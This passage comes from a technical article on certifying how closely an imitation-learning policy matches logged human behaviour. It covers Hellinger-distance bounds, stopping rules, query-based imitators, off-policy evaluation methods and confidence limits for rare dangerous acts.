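Older analyses used the log to limit the error at a typical step and then multiplied by the number of steps. A limit of 0.002 per step becomes 2 over a 1,000-step episode, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. Foster and colleagues get a limit for the whole episode that is about as small as the per-step one. The reason is easiest to see when people always do the same thing in the same situation. Until the imitator first departs from the human policy, it visits the same situations the human would. The probability that the two ever disagree during an episode is therefore the same whether we count along human episodes or the imitator's own, so we can measure it from the human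 log.

The guarantee can still depend on length through the size of the policy class. If people may follow a different rule at each of 1,000 steps, $\ln|\Pi|$ is 1,000 times as large as it is when they follow a single rule throughout. The behaviour may also become more complex as length increases. In one of Foster and colleagues' experiments, a network had to close nested brackets in the right order. Longer strings required a more complex network, and the imitator's errors increased with length.

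### Acts that humans never take

Suppose people never take some act, and the imitator takes it in a fraction $b$ of episodes. The squared Hellinger distance is then at least $b$, because each episode $x$ containing the act adds $(\sqrt{0}-\sqrt{q(x)})^2=q(x)$ to it. Hence

$$b\le D_H^2\le\frac{2\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}.$$

This uses the definition in the first section, which is also Foster and colleagues' definition. Many papers halve the squared Hellinger distance, and $b$ is then at most twice their number. At 95% confidence, the limits are:

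| Class of policies | $\ln\lvert\Pi\rvert$ | Limit on $b$ with 10,000 episodes | Episodes for a limit of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 candidates | 6.9 | 0.2% | 2,000 |
| Every fixed choice among 5 actions in 100 situations | 161 | 3.3% | 33,000 |
| Network with a million 16-bit parameters | 11 million | none | 2.2 billion |
| Network with a billion 16-bit parameters | 11 billion | none | 2.2 trillion |

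For a limit of one in a million, even the class of 1,000 candidates needs 20 million episodes. The table applies to the policy that maximises the probability of the log. If a developer trained the network in some other way, the certifier has to use $G$.

If people do take the act, with probability $a$, the same sum gives $\sqrt b\le\sqrt a+D_H$, and therefore $b\le 2a+2D_H^2$. Foster and colleagues state this with $D_H^2$ in place of $2D_H^2$, which is slightly too strong for their definition. For example, if $a=0.0001$, $b=0.01$ and the two policies otherwise behave alike, their upper bound on $b$ is 0.0083, which is below its actual value. Constant factors like this don't affect how the required log size grows with the desired precision, but they do matter for a certificate. With $D_H^2=0.002$, an act that people take once in a million episodes could still occur in about one in 480 of the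 imitator's episodes.

### Situations missing from the log

A certifier who has a complete list of the possible states doesn't have to guess a class, because $\Pi$ can contain every policy on that list. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, analyse a simple learner for this case. In each state at each step, it copies the frequencies of the human actions in the log. For a list of $S$ states, episodes of $T$ steps and rewards between 0 and 1 per step, they show that the learner's expected total reward falls short of the human's by at most about

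$$\frac{ST^2}{N}$$

when people always act the same way in a given state. If people vary, the limit gains a factor of $\log N$. The number of possible actions doesn't matter.

All of this expected shortfall comes from episodes in which the learner reaches a state that the log doesn't contain. Suppose that people are in some state at a given step with probability $w$. The state is absent from all $N$ logged episodes at that step with probability $(1-w)^N$, so it adds $w(1-w)^N$ to the expected probability of an unfamiliar state there. This is at most $1/(eN)$ for any $w$. With 100 states, 1,000 steps and a million logged episodes, the total over all states and steps is at most 0.037, so on average at least 96% of human episodes contain only states that are in the log. A later section explains how to estimate the probability of reaching an unfamiliar state without a list of states.

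When people vary in what they do, "expected" means an average over logs as well as episodes, which makes the result less useful for certification. Suppose a state occurs once in the log, and people in that state pull out 1% of the time and otherwise wait. The learner will always do whatever the logged driver did there. Averaged over many logs, it pulls out 1% of the time, as people do. But a certificate covers one frozen model, which might always pull out. Foster and colleagues prove that a single trained model can't in general be guaranteed a shortfall proportional to $1/N$. For some human policies, the shortfall is at least proportional to $1/\sqrt N$ with probability at least 1/8.

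Rajaraman and colleagues also prove that $ST^2/N$ is the best possible worst-case rate, even if the learner may ask the human what to do in the states it reaches during its $N$ training episodes. After training, the learner still meets states in which it never asked.

Asking the human questions can help in particular cases, though. Foster and colleagues construct an example with two possible human policies and one state that would reveal which is the true one. The human never enters that state, so the log can't contain it. A learner that goes there and asks the human identifies the policy after a few episodes.

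### Stopping when rival explanations disagree

The guarantees so far apply to the environment that produced the log. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) studies what happens when conditions change, for example when a car that learned on dry roads has to drive in snow. It assumes that the developer has human records from both environments. The original records contain situations and actions, but the new ones contain only situations, like dashcam video without the steering commands.

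Their method, SeqRejectron, is simplest when people always act the same way in the same situation:

1. Keep every policy in $\Pi$ that matches all the logged actions. If realizability holds, the human policy is one of them.
2. Choose one of these policies as the imitator.
3. Use the records from the new environment to choose some of the others as validators.
4. Run the imitator for as long as every validator would take the same action, and stop at the first disagreement.

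The method fails if the imitator departs from the human policy while all the validators still agree with the imitator. A limited number of validators is enough to make this unlikely. Suppose $K$ validators and one challenger are drawn at random from the same distribution over the remaining policies. On any recorded episode, by symmetry, each of the $K+1$ policies is equally likely to be the first to disagree with the imitator, so the challenger disagrees before all the validators with probability at most $1/(K+1)$. A minimax argument then gives a way of drawing validators that works against every possible challenger, including the human policy. $K$ depends on the desired accuracy but not on episode length or the size of $\Pi$.

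The records from the new environment contain the situations humans reach there. This is enough because the imitator reaches the same situations until it first disagrees with the human.

Goel and colleagues prove upper limits on how often the imitator stops in the original environment and on how much its expected cost before it stops in the new environment exceeds the human's. With 1,000 candidate policies, 95% confidence and 485,000 episodes of each type, we can choose settings that use 700 validators and limit stopping to at most 2% of episodes in the original environment. If a crash costs 1 and nothing else has a cost, the imitator's probability of crashing before it stops in the new environment is then at most 7 percentage points higher than the human's.

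A policy that always continues cannot have such a guarantee. If two policies fit the log equally well but only one brakes on snow, the human could be following either, and more data from dry roads may never show which. SeqRejectron stops when the two disagree, so it doesn't have to decide which one the human follows.

The guarantee doesn't cover how far the imitator gets before stopping, and in a very different environment it may stop immediately. The cost comparison also excludes what happens after it stops, although stopping on a motorway can be dangerous. Goel and colleagues therefore study a second version in which the human takes over and costs count until the end of the episode. This guarantee rules out an imitator that often hands over control just before an unavoidable crash, but it requires a human driver in the car.

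When people vary in how they act, a single disagreement is no longer meaningful. The method instead keeps a running total, for each validator, of the squared Hellinger distance between the validator's action probabilities and the imitator's, and stops when any total exceeds a threshold $\theta$. The squared Hellinger distance between the human's and the imitator's stopped episodes is then at most $3(\theta+\eta)$, where $\eta$ is the accuracy setting that determines the number of validators. This distance is defined with a factor of one half, so the probability that the imitator does something people never do before it stops is at most $6(\theta+\eta)$. Goel and colleagues also prove that some problems of this type, even with one-step episodes, require a number of labelled examples proportional to $1/\varepsilon^3$ to bring both the stopping rate and the extra loss below $\varepsilon$, so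 halving $\varepsilon$ takes eight times as much data.

They tested the idea in a simulated moon landing, with 30 episodes in the original environment, which had no wind, and 30 in a new one with wind. A neural network stood in for the human. With three validators and $\theta=2$, the imitator almost never handed over control without wind but often did with wind. For this $\theta$, however, the theorem's upper bound on the squared distance is above 6, which tells us nothing new because the squared distance, as they define it, can't exceed 1. They also used a practical shortcut to choose the validators. The experiment therefore suggests that the stopping rule can be useful, but it doesn't produce a certificate.

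The method also tolerates some failure of realizability. Let $\Delta$ be the probability that the best policy in the class departs from the human policy at least once in an episode, in whichever environment this is more likely. If the human policy is deterministic, both limits grow by about $\sqrt\Delta$, ignoring constants and logarithms. A best policy that departs from the human in 1% of episodes therefore adds about 0.1 to each limit, and one that departs in 1 of every 10,000 episodes adds about 0.01.

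### Asking the human

Cohen and colleagues study an imitator that asks the human when its models disagree and learns from the answer. It starts with a prior weight for each model in a countable class and updates the weights by Bayes' rule. At each step it selects as leading models those whose weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of all models ranked as high or higher. Its probability of taking each action is the lowest probability that any leading model assigns to that action, and it asks the human with the remaining probability.

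Suppose the three leading models assign probabilities of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.2 to pulling out, and 0.99, 0.98 and 0.8 to waiting. The imitator uses the lowest probability for each action, so it pulls out with probability 0.01, waits with probability 0.8 and asks with the remaining probability of 0.19. If one of the three models is the true human policy, the imitator is no more likely than the human to pull out or to wait.

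When the imitator asks for help, the human chooses the action. If the probability of asking is $\theta_t$ and the human's probability for an action is $p(a)$, the total probability of the action is at most $(1+\theta_t)\,p(a)$. This bounds the density ratio. Safety arguments require such a bound, and a log alone can't provide one. With probability at least $1-\alpha/w$, where $w$ is the prior weight of the true policy, the true policy is always among the leading models, so the bound holds at every step.

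Cohen and colleagues also show that asking becomes rarer. For $A$ possible actions, the expected sum of $\theta_t^3$ over all time is at most

$$s=\frac{A}{\alpha^3}\Big(\frac{24}{w}+12\Big).$$

The imitator-first KL after $t$ steps is at most the expected sum of the asking probabilities, apart from corrections for the case where the true policy drops out of the leading models. By Hölder's inequality, this sum is at most $t^{2/3}s^{1/3}$. The bound grows with $t$, but the average per step goes to zero.

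Their theorem on events that are unlikely under the human gives discouraging numbers. With two actions, $w=0.1$ and $\alpha=0.001$, $s$ is about $5\times10^{11}$. Over 1,000 steps, the theorem's limit is below 1 only for events whose probability under the human is less than about $10^{-345{,}000}$. The result is much stronger for acts that the human would never take. The imitator never causes them unless the true policy drops out of the leading models, which here has a probability of at most 1%.

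The imitator can do far better in practice than the theorem guarantees. In a toy problem about recommending restaurants to a travel agency's clients, with half a million candidate models, it queried the human about 487 times in 32,768 steps. Over 20 runs, no client left because of recommendations that didn't match the human's.

Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that realizability is often unrealistic. They can make it more plausible by including every computer program that runs within a given time limit among the candidate policies, with less weight on longer programs. But $\alpha$ has to be smaller than $w$, so $s$ grows at least as fast as $1/w^4$. For a human policy that takes 100 bits to describe, $w$ is roughly $2^{-100}$ and $s$ is more than $10^{120}$. Foster and colleagues' bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of policies.

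Part of the argument still holds if we stop the learning and freeze the leading models. If the true policy is among them, the lowest probability they give an action never exceeds the human's, even in situations that nobody has recorded. So, except with probability $\alpha/w$, a frozen version that may refuse to act never takes an action that the human never would. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* proposes using such an imitator to restrain reward-seeking agents, but notes that nobody knows how to approximate it with a practical model.

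The queries let the human act when the models disagree, whereas a frozen model that must always act has to assign the leftover probability to some action. If one leading model always brakes and another always swerves, the lowest probability any leading model gives is zero for both actions, and either choice might be something the human would never do.

The answers also supply new data exactly where the models' predictions differ. The proof that asking becomes rare depends on this data, and the bounds on KL and on rare events depend in turn on asking becoming rare. A frozen imitator that keeps meeting situations like the one with 0.19 left over will go on refusing 19% of the time, and has a 1.5% chance of getting through 20 of them without refusing.

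## Off-policy evaluation: estimating the imitator's outcomes from human records

A developer who worries mainly about crashes needs to know only how often the imitator would crash, and can do without a limit on every difference between the imitator and people. Running the imitator would measure its crash rate, but on a public road each failure is a real crash. Off-policy evaluation tries to estimate the rate from records of how another policy behaved, in this case the human one. *Non-asymptotic Confidence Intervals of Off-policy Evaluation* (Feng, Tang and colleagues, 2021) names medical treatment and autonomous driving as fields that need such estimates because trials are expensive or impossible.

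### Reweighting human episodes

The basic method, importance sampling, counts a human episode more heavily if the imitator would produce it more often. Let $A$ be the set of episodes that contain the outcome. Then

$$P_q(A)=\sum_{x\in A}P_p(x)\,\frac{P_q(x)}{P_p(x)}=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\big[w(x)\,\mathbf 1\{x\in A\}\big],\qquad w(x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{q(a_t\mid h_t)}{p(a_t\mid h_t)} .$$

The environment's probabilities cancel, as they did in the chain rule for KL. The certifier adds up the weights of the logged episodes that contain the outcome and divides by $N$. This estimate is right on average, provided that people have some chance of doing anything the imitator might do.

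Suppose each episode has two junctions like the one in the first section, where people pull out 1% of the time and the imitator 5%. The density ratio is 5 for pulling out and 0.96 for waiting. A typical log of 10,000 human episodes looks like this:

| Times the driver pulled out | Human episodes | Weight | Weighted number | Episodes where another car braked hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,801 | 0.92 | 9,025 | 0 |
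| 1 | 198 | 4.80 | 950 | 20 |
| 2 | 1 | 25 | 25 | 1 |

The weighted numbers are what we would expect from 10,000 runs of the imitator. Another car had to brake hard in 21 of the 10,000 human episodes, or 0.21%. The estimate for the imitator is $(20\times4.80+25)/10{,}000$, or 1.2%.

A single episode, in which the driver pulled out twice, accounts for a fifth of that estimate. About 37% of logs this size contain no such episode, and the estimate would then be 0.96%. With two such episodes, it would be 1.5%.

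### What the log is worth after reweighting

The spread of the weights determines how noisy the estimate is. Their average is 1, and their average square is

$$\mathbb{E}_p[w^2]=\sum_x\frac{q(x)^2}{p(x)}=1+\sum_x\frac{(q(x)-p(x))^2}{p(x)}=1+\chi^2(q\,\|\,p),$$

where the last term is the chi-squared distance with the imitator first. The usual rule of thumb is that the reweighted log is worth $N/(1+\chi^2)$ equally weighted episodes, its effective sample size. The distance is 0.162 for one junction. The average squares multiply when the steps are independent, so two junctions give $1.162^2=1.35$, and 10,000 episodes are worth about 7,400.

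An episode's importance weight is the product of its per-step probability ratios, so small differences between the imitator and people that do little harm over two steps ruin the estimate over many. If the imitator pulls out 2% of the time where people do so 1% of the time, the chi-squared distance is about 0.01 per step. Over 1,000 independent steps, the average squared weight is $1.01^{1000}$, or about 21,000, so a log of a million episodes has an effective sample size of about 48.

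Importance sampling works much better when the imitator behaves more like people. If the imitator pulls out 1.15% of the time, its KL over 1,000 steps is about 0.1, the budget from the first section. The average square of the weights is then 1.26, so 10,000 episodes give an effective sample size of about 8,000. However, the certifier doesn't know beforehand whether their imitator is this close to people.

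Effective sample size can also overstate how precisely the log estimates a particular outcome. In the two-junction example, the estimate of 1.2% has a standard error of 0.33 percentage points. Running the imitator for 1,100 episodes would be just as precise, yet the rule of thumb gives an effective sample size of 7,400. The difference arises because hard braking happens only in the few episodes with large weights.

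Several refinements reduce the noise. To estimate events at step 10, the certifier can leave out the ratios from later steps. They can also divide by the sum of the weights instead of by $N$, which introduces a small bias but keeps the estimate between 0 and 1. Feng and colleagues report that long episodes remain a problem for the classical estimators even with such changes.

A certificate also needs a margin of error that holds with known confidence, and the simplest margin is proportional to the largest possible weight. With a largest weight of 25 and 10,000 episodes, Hoeffding's inequality adds 31 percentage points to the estimate of 1.2%. Inequalities that use the observed variance give smaller margins, but most still need a limit on the weights. For 1,000 junctions, the largest weight is $5^{1000}$, or about $10^{699}$. When $p$ is unknown, the certifier can't calculate the largest weight,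 because that requires a bound on the density ratio that samples can't provide.

### Estimating the human probabilities

In much research on off-policy evaluation, the recorded policy is a program whose action probabilities are available. A human log contains only the actions, so the certifier has to estimate the human's action probabilities, which form the denominator of every importance weight.

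In *Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy*, Hanna, Niekum and Stone (2019) fitted the recorded policy to the same episodes that they then reweighted. In their experiments, which included a small grid world and simulated robots, this often gave a lower mean squared error than using the true probabilities. It also often beat estimating the policy from separate data.

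Suppose, for example, that people and the imitator both turn left at a fork half the time, and that the left road has a toll. By chance, 60 of the 100 logged drivers turned left. With the true probabilities, every weight is 1, and the estimate is that the imitator pays the toll 60% of the time. With the logged frequency as the estimate of $p$, each left turn gets a weight of $0.5/0.6$, and the estimate is exactly 50%, because the fitted policy corrects for the surplus of left turns in the log.

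Hanna and colleagues prove that the estimate approaches the true value as the log grows, as long as the true policy belongs to the class they fit. The guarantees in the previous section also depend on this assumption, called realizability. In the limit, the estimate's variance is no higher than it would be with the true probabilities. The result doesn't bound the error for a log of a given size.

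The method fails if the fitted policy is too flexible. When every situation occurs once, the logged frequency of each recorded action is 1. The weight of an episode is then the imitator's probability for it, which is about $e^{-1000}$ for an episode with a log-loss of 1,000 nats, so the estimated rate of any outcome, however common, is practically zero. Hanna and colleagues recommend using separate validation data to choose the class of fitted policy and limit overfitting, but they found signs that the model with the lowest held-out loss may not give the best estimate.

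### When the estimate of people is the imitator

The imitator is already trained to predict what people do, so the developer could use it as the estimate of $p$. Every ratio would then be $q/q=1$, and importance sampling would return the human average. In the two-junction example, the estimate would be 0.21% instead of 1.2%.

Hardly anyone would do this on purpose, but a second network trained on the same records can have nearly the same effect. With an estimate $\hat p$ in place of $p$, the method on average returns

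$$\sum_{x\in A}q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{\hat p(x)} .$$

Wherever $\hat p$ shares the imitator's errors, $q/\hat p$ is close to 1 and the method just counts human outcomes. In the example from earlier sections, people pull out only when there is a gap in the traffic, 1% of the time. If the imitator and $\hat p$ are both networks that ignore the traffic but pull out equally often, all the weights are 1. The log contains no collisions, so the estimated collision rate is zero, although when the imitator pulls out, there is nearly always no gap. When people are safer than the imitator, which is what a certifier would usually fear, this kind of error makes the imitator look safer than it is.

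The certifier can check whether the weights average 1, as they should if $\hat p$ is right and people sometimes do everything the imitator does. In this example they average exactly 1, so this check reveals no problem. An adequate check must show that $\hat p$ is close to $p$, which amounts to a fidelity certificate for $\hat p$. With that certificate, the certifier could compare the imitator with $\hat p$ by direct calculation, or deploy $\hat p$ instead.

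The certifier can also estimate the ratio without estimating $p$, by training a classifier to tell human actions from the imitator's and converting its odds into a density ratio. *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) used a classifier-based ratio for the importance-sampling baseline in its tests on language models. This approach is still circular, because a classifier that can't tell the two kinds of action apart gives even odds, which again means a weight of 1.

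### Harm outside the human record

Knowing $p$ exactly would not have exposed the collisions either. People never pull out without a gap, so no logged episode contains that action, and there is nothing to reweight. In general, importance sampling estimates only the part of $P_q(A)$ that comes from episodes people sometimes produce, so it leaves out any harm the imitator causes by doing things people never do.

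The usual diagnostics don't reveal this. Consider again the imitator that matches people except in 0.1% of episodes, where it shows a habit no human has, and suppose the habit is catastrophic. Every logged episode has a weight of 0.999, so the effective sample size is the full $N$ and no weight is large. The estimated rate of catastrophe is zero, with a standard error of zero.

The only remaining sign is that the average weight is 0.999 instead of 1. If $p$ is known, the expected shortfall is the probability that the imitator produces an episode people never produce. A cautious certifier could count every such episode as harmful and add this probability to the estimate. When the two drivers differ in whether they look for gaps, the true weights average 0.98 for a single decision, because no human would make about 2% of the imitator's decisions. But if $p$ is estimated, a shortfall of 0.001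 is meaningful only if the estimated probabilities of whole episodes are accurate to about 0.1%.

Acts that are very rare among people cause almost the same trouble. Suppose people do something in one episode in a million and the imitator does it in one in a hundred. There is a 99% chance that a log of 10,000 human episodes contains no instance of it, which makes the estimate of the imitator's rate zero. If the log contains one instance, that episode has a weight of 10,000 and the estimate is 100%. The average over all possible logs is the correct 1%, but any single log gives either zero or at least 100%.

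### Adding a model of the outcomes

Doubly robust estimates combine the weights with a second source of information, a model $\hat g$ that predicts the outcome from a situation and an action. For single decisions, in the form that Xiang and colleagues use, the estimate is

$$\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}\hat g(\tilde h_j,\tilde a_j)+\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{q(a_i\mid h_i)}{p(a_i\mid h_i)}\big(g_i-\hat g(h_i,a_i)\big).$$

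The first sum is the predicted outcome for $M$ actions $\tilde a_j$ sampled from the imitator. The second sum corrects it with the model's errors on the logged outcomes $g_i$.

Suppose a tenth of pull-outs at a junction force another car to brake hard. The imitator pulls out 5% of the time, so its true rate of hard braking is 0.5%. If the model predicts hard braking after only 5% of pull-outs, it estimates that rate at 0.25%. Among 10,000 human decisions there are 100 pull-outs and 10 cases of hard braking, where the model predicted 5. The imitator pulls out five times as often as the humans, so the surplus of 5 cases gets a weight of 5. This adds $25/10{,}000$, or 0.25%, and brings the estimate to the correct 0.5%.

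If the outcome model had been right, it would have predicted 10 cases and left no surplus to correct, so wrong weights would have caused no error on average. The estimate is called doubly robust because it needs only the weights or the outcome model to be right. If both are wrong, that guarantee is lost, but the estimate can still be an improvement. With the circular weights of 1 and the poor model, the estimate at this junction is 0.30%, which is too low but closer to the true rate than the 0.1% that circular weights give without a model.

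For acts outside the human record, the correction is always zero, so the estimate depends on $\hat g$ alone. A model fitted to the log is trained on no examples of these acts. The certifier might do better with a prediction from another source, such as a physical simulation of traffic or a person who reads the imitator's replies, but then the evidence no longer comes from the log.

Long texts can have much the same problem even when no single word is unusual. Xiang and colleagues prove that when almost all the density ratios are close to zero, the correction nearly vanishes and the estimate keeps most of the outcome model's error. The ratios still average 1 over all possible logs, so a few rare ones must be enormous, which also makes the variance large.

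### Intervals that don't use the human probabilities

Some methods avoid $p$ altogether by working with single steps. Given the situation and the action, what happens next doesn't depend on who acted, so each logged step is evidence about the environment whatever policy produced it. These methods use a value function $Q(h,a)$, the expected amount of future harm if someone takes action $a$ in situation $h$ and the imitator acts from then on. It satisfies the Bellman equation

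$$Q(h,a)=\mathbb{E}\big[r+\gamma\,Q(h',a')\big],$$

where $r$ is the immediate harm, $h'$ is the next situation, $a'$ is the imitator's action there and $\gamma$ is a factor slightly below 1 that discounts later harm. The log supplies $h$, $a$, $r$ and $h'$, and the certifier can draw $a'$ from the frozen imitator.

Feng and colleagues start with a class of candidate value functions. They discard any that violate the equation on the logged steps by more than the true value function plausibly would by chance. The interval runs from the lowest to the highest harm that the remaining candidates predict from the start of an episode. They call this the primal bound.

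Their dual bound gives each logged step a weight, takes the weighted average of the logged harm, and adds a penalty for how far the reweighted log is from the situations the imitator would visit. Any choice of weights gives a valid upper limit, so stopping the search for weights too early makes the interval wider but still valid. The allowance for chance shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ in the number of steps $n$, and the steps don't have to be independent.

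In exchange, the certifier has to assume that the true value function is in the chosen class. Feng and colleagues prove that without such a restriction the interval is infinite, unless the log covers every situation in which an episode can start. The interval's correctness rests on what they call an "un-checkable model assumption". A certifier can sometimes rule out a class because no function in it fits the log, but can't confirm that a class contains the true value function.

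*CoinDICE* (Dai, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) computes a confidence interval for the imitator's value by reweighting the $n$ logged steps. The interval runs from the lowest to the highest value estimated under any weights within a small distance of equal weights, about $3.84/n$ for 95% confidence. The method estimates how often the imitator would visit each combination of situation and action relative to the log, so it never multiplies ratios along an episode.

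CoinDICE also assumes that the value function is a combination of features the certifier chooses. If no combination fits exactly, the error is at most twice the largest gap between the value function and its best approximation. Dai and colleagues treat the logged steps as independent draws, though they say the results can extend to long recordings of processes that mix quickly. Their main coverage theorem holds in the limit of a large log, and they give a separate guarantee for finite logs.

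Both methods require the record of each situation to include everything that affects what happens next, so the unrecorded sirens from the first section would bias their estimates too.

Feng and colleagues' interval has a clear advantage over importance sampling when the log has no examples of an act. Many candidate value functions may then fit the log equally well, so the interval widens, whereas importance sampling can give an estimate of zero harm. How much the interval widens depends on the class of functions considered. If the class allows only smooth functions, each one must value pulling out into a two-second gap about the same as pulling out into a three-second gap, and the interval may be narrow and wrong.

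### Evaluating language-model agents from logs

In most recent applications of off-policy evaluation to language models, a language model made the logged decisions and people, if involved at all, supplied the ratings. Certification instead uses logged human decisions, but these applications still show how the methods perform on long, varied behaviour.

In *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, Ozolcer and Bae (2025) studied a health coach built on a language model. Seven students used it over several days and rated 280 of its 350 replies. Ozolcer and Bae wanted to know how the coach would have done if it had always or never used tools such as web search or code. To keep the problem small, they reduced each reply to a choice among four tool options and a choice between a concise and a detailed style.

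The probabilities behind the coach's choices were unknown, so classifiers estimated them. The calibration error, the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies, was 0.050 for style and 0.157 for tools. The error for tools is large enough to matter, because if the classifier gives a probability of 0.25 to a tool that the coach uses 41% of the time, every weight for that tool is 1.6 times too large.

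Few weights were very large. Ozolcer and Bae capped them at 50, which affected at most 0.29% of replies. But each weight covered a single reply with eight possible combinations of choices, and the "always" policy picked its tools in the logged proportions to stay close to the data. Ozolcer and Bae make no claim about whole conversations.

Always using tools had the highest estimated total score, 0.304, with a 95% interval from 0.001 to 0.524. Never using them scored 0.044, with an interval from −0.045 to 0.198, so the ranking is uncertain. For users with low health literacy and high self-confidence, constant tool use appeared to lower both the objective score and satisfaction, which is not visible in the average. With seven users in four groups, this finding is tentative and needs follow-up. No users tried the alternative policies to test the estimates.

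Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) did have true outcomes to compare with in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*. They trained a simulator on between 256 and 744 logged episodes of one or more language-model agents, then ran a different agent inside it. The tasks were answering questions, doing science experiments and household chores in separate text games, and shopping on a mock website. To vary the agents' quality, they replaced some, all or none of each agent's actions with random ones.

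The simulator put these agents in roughly the right order. Over six comparisons, the rank correlation between estimated and true scores averaged 0.82 for the simulator and −0.61 for importance sampling. At the middle level of randomness, the density ratios of whole episodes spanned 16 to 30 orders of magnitude. The comparison is somewhat unfair to importance sampling because the logged agents always chose their most likely output. Their true policy was therefore deterministic, and the probabilities in the denominators were only a substitute.

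Five of the six comparisons used only five levels of randomness, and the 95% interval for the weakest correlation runs from −0.91 to 1. Ranking agents by how randomly they act can also be too easy a test. Liu and colleagues found that one standard baseline scored about 0.9 nearly everywhere because the value of its formula falls as randomness rises, whatever the agent does. After they corrected this, its average score fell to 0.10.

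The simulator's absolute estimates were far too high:

| Task | True score, no random actions | Estimate | True score, all actions random | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 0.165 | 0.508 | 0.065 | 0.364 |
| Science experiments | 0.141 | 0.589 | 0.016 | 0.478 |
| Chores, earlier agent | 0.153 | 0.554 | 0.000 | 0.541 |
| Chores, later agent | 0.250 | 0.792 | 0.000 | 0.778 |
| Shopping | 0.073 | 0.484 | 0.032 | 0.458 |

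An agent that acted at random never completed a chore in the real environment, but the simulator scored it 0.54 or 0.78. One reason may be that Liu and colleagues trained the simulator on successful episodes five times as often as on others, to make up for their rarity. They acknowledge that rank correlation doesn't measure whether the absolute values are right. A developer could use such a simulator to pick the better of two imitators, but not to certify one, because a certificate is a claim about an absolute rate. They also couldn't judge the accuracy of the simulator's estimates from its loss on held-out data, so they had no easy way to notice the problem without running the agents.

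In the household game's logs, an agent wrote "go to garbagecan 1.", and the software replaced it with "go to cabinet 1" because the original wasn't a permitted command. Calculating the correct weight for that step requires the probability of every text that the software would have turned into the same command, and there are too many to list. Human logs have the same problem if an interface corrects what people type or a car's stability control modifies the driver's inputs.

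Xiang and colleagues avoid density ratios by comparing the meanings of answers. They use human ratings of an older model's answers to estimate how people would rate a newer model's. A certifier could replace the older model's answers with logged human replies whose outcomes are known, and the newer model's with fresh replies from the imitator. The method, OTROPE, turns each answer, together with its question, into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It then weights the rated answers so that, as a group, they resemble the new ones as closely as possible. Without a smoothing term that the researchers add for speed, each rated answer's weight is the share of new answers closer to it than to any other rated answer. These weights replace the density ratios in the doubly robust formula, and a group of small language models supplies the predictions $\hat g$.

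They tested it on two collections of human preferences, estimating how often people would prefer one model's answers to those of its rivals. For GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, the average error was 0.049 when they combined the small models' judgments by learned weights, compared with 0.088 for the ordinary doubly robust estimate and 0.414 for importance sampling. On RewardBench 2, the errors were between 0.066 and 0.103 and varied a lot between repetitions. When they replaced the meaning-based representation with word counts, the doubly robust method tied with theirs in one of four comparisons and beat it in another.

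OTROPE assumes that rated answers exist near every kind of answer the new model gives, and that the prediction error changes smoothly with meaning. The guaranteed rate at which its error shrinks also depends on how many dimensions the answers really vary in. With ten dimensions, halving the part of the error bound that depends on the number of rated answers takes about 1,000 times as many rated answers. The method covers only single replies, and Xiang and colleagues leave conversations to later work.

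For rare harms, the weakest assumption is smoothness, which means that similar texts have similar outcomes. Liu and colleagues trained their own text representation because a general-purpose one can place two texts that differ only in a negation close together, even when their consequences are opposite. If an imitator tells a patient to take ten tablets where people write one, the closest rated answer may well be the correct human one, and an outcome model that doesn't distinguish the two will rate the overdose as good advice.

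## Rare dangerous acts: what zero occurrences can prove

Reweighting human episodes can't estimate the rate of an act that never occurs in them. Its absence is still evidence that the act is rare, because a common act would probably have turned up, and we can calculate how strong that evidence is.

### Three divided by the number of episodes

Suppose an act occurs with probability $b$ in each episode, independently of the others. The chance that $N$ episodes contain no occurrence is $(1-b)^N$. After a clean record we can rule out, at 95% confidence, every $b$ for which this chance is below 5%. The largest value that survives is

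$$b=1-0.05^{1/N}\approx\frac{\ln 20}{N}\approx\frac3N .$$

Showing with 95% confidence that an act occurs in at most one in a million episodes takes about three million episodes without an occurrence. Raising the confidence to 99.9999% takes 14 million, less than five times as many.

No other analysis of the same count can justify a smaller limit. If a certificate gave a smaller limit after a clean record, an act whose true rate was slightly above it would still produce clean records more than 5% of the time, and the certificate would be wrong each time.

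A single occurrence raises the limit to $4.7/N$, and ten raise it to $17/N$. An imitator's true rate must be well below the limit for it to have a good chance of showing no occurrences. Three million episodes will contain no occurrences only 22% of the time if the true rate is one in two million, but 90% of the time if it is one in 30 million. Even a proven limit of one in a million allows 100 occurrences in a deployment of 100 million episodes.

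### People, the imitator and the trigger

Take the case of a child who runs into the road and a driver who fails to brake. The calculation applies to three different rates:

| Rate per episode | Evidence | 95% limit | What would lower the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| People fail to brake for a child | 10,000 human episodes, no failure | 1 in 3,300 | More human episodes |
| The imitator fails to brake for a child | 3 million runs, no failure | 1 in a million | More runs of the imitator |
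| A child runs into the road | 10,000 recorded episodes, no child | 1 in 3,300 | More records of traffic |

Acts this rare barely affect held-out log-loss, so the natural alternative is to run the imitator and count how often it commits them. Sampling the model can lower the upper bound only on the imitator's rate, not on the human rate. A low count therefore shows that the imitator rarely commits the act, but not that it resembles people. For a purely harmful act, a low rate may be all a developer needs.

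However, each run needs a fresh situation. If a developer starts 300 runs from each of 10,000 recorded situations, the total is three million, but a trigger missing from those situations may be missing from every run, so the limit for new situations is still about 1 in 3,300. A company that answers customers can easily collect more situations, because it receives millions of messages and the test needs no human replies to them. For driving, the situations have to come from real roads or a simulator, and if they come from a simulator, the limit holds only for simulated traffic.

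The $3/N$ limit also assumes that every occurrence of the act is recognised. If a detector misses 20% of occurrences, the limit rises to $3.75/N$, and a detector that always misses one form of the act provides no limit on how often that form occurs.

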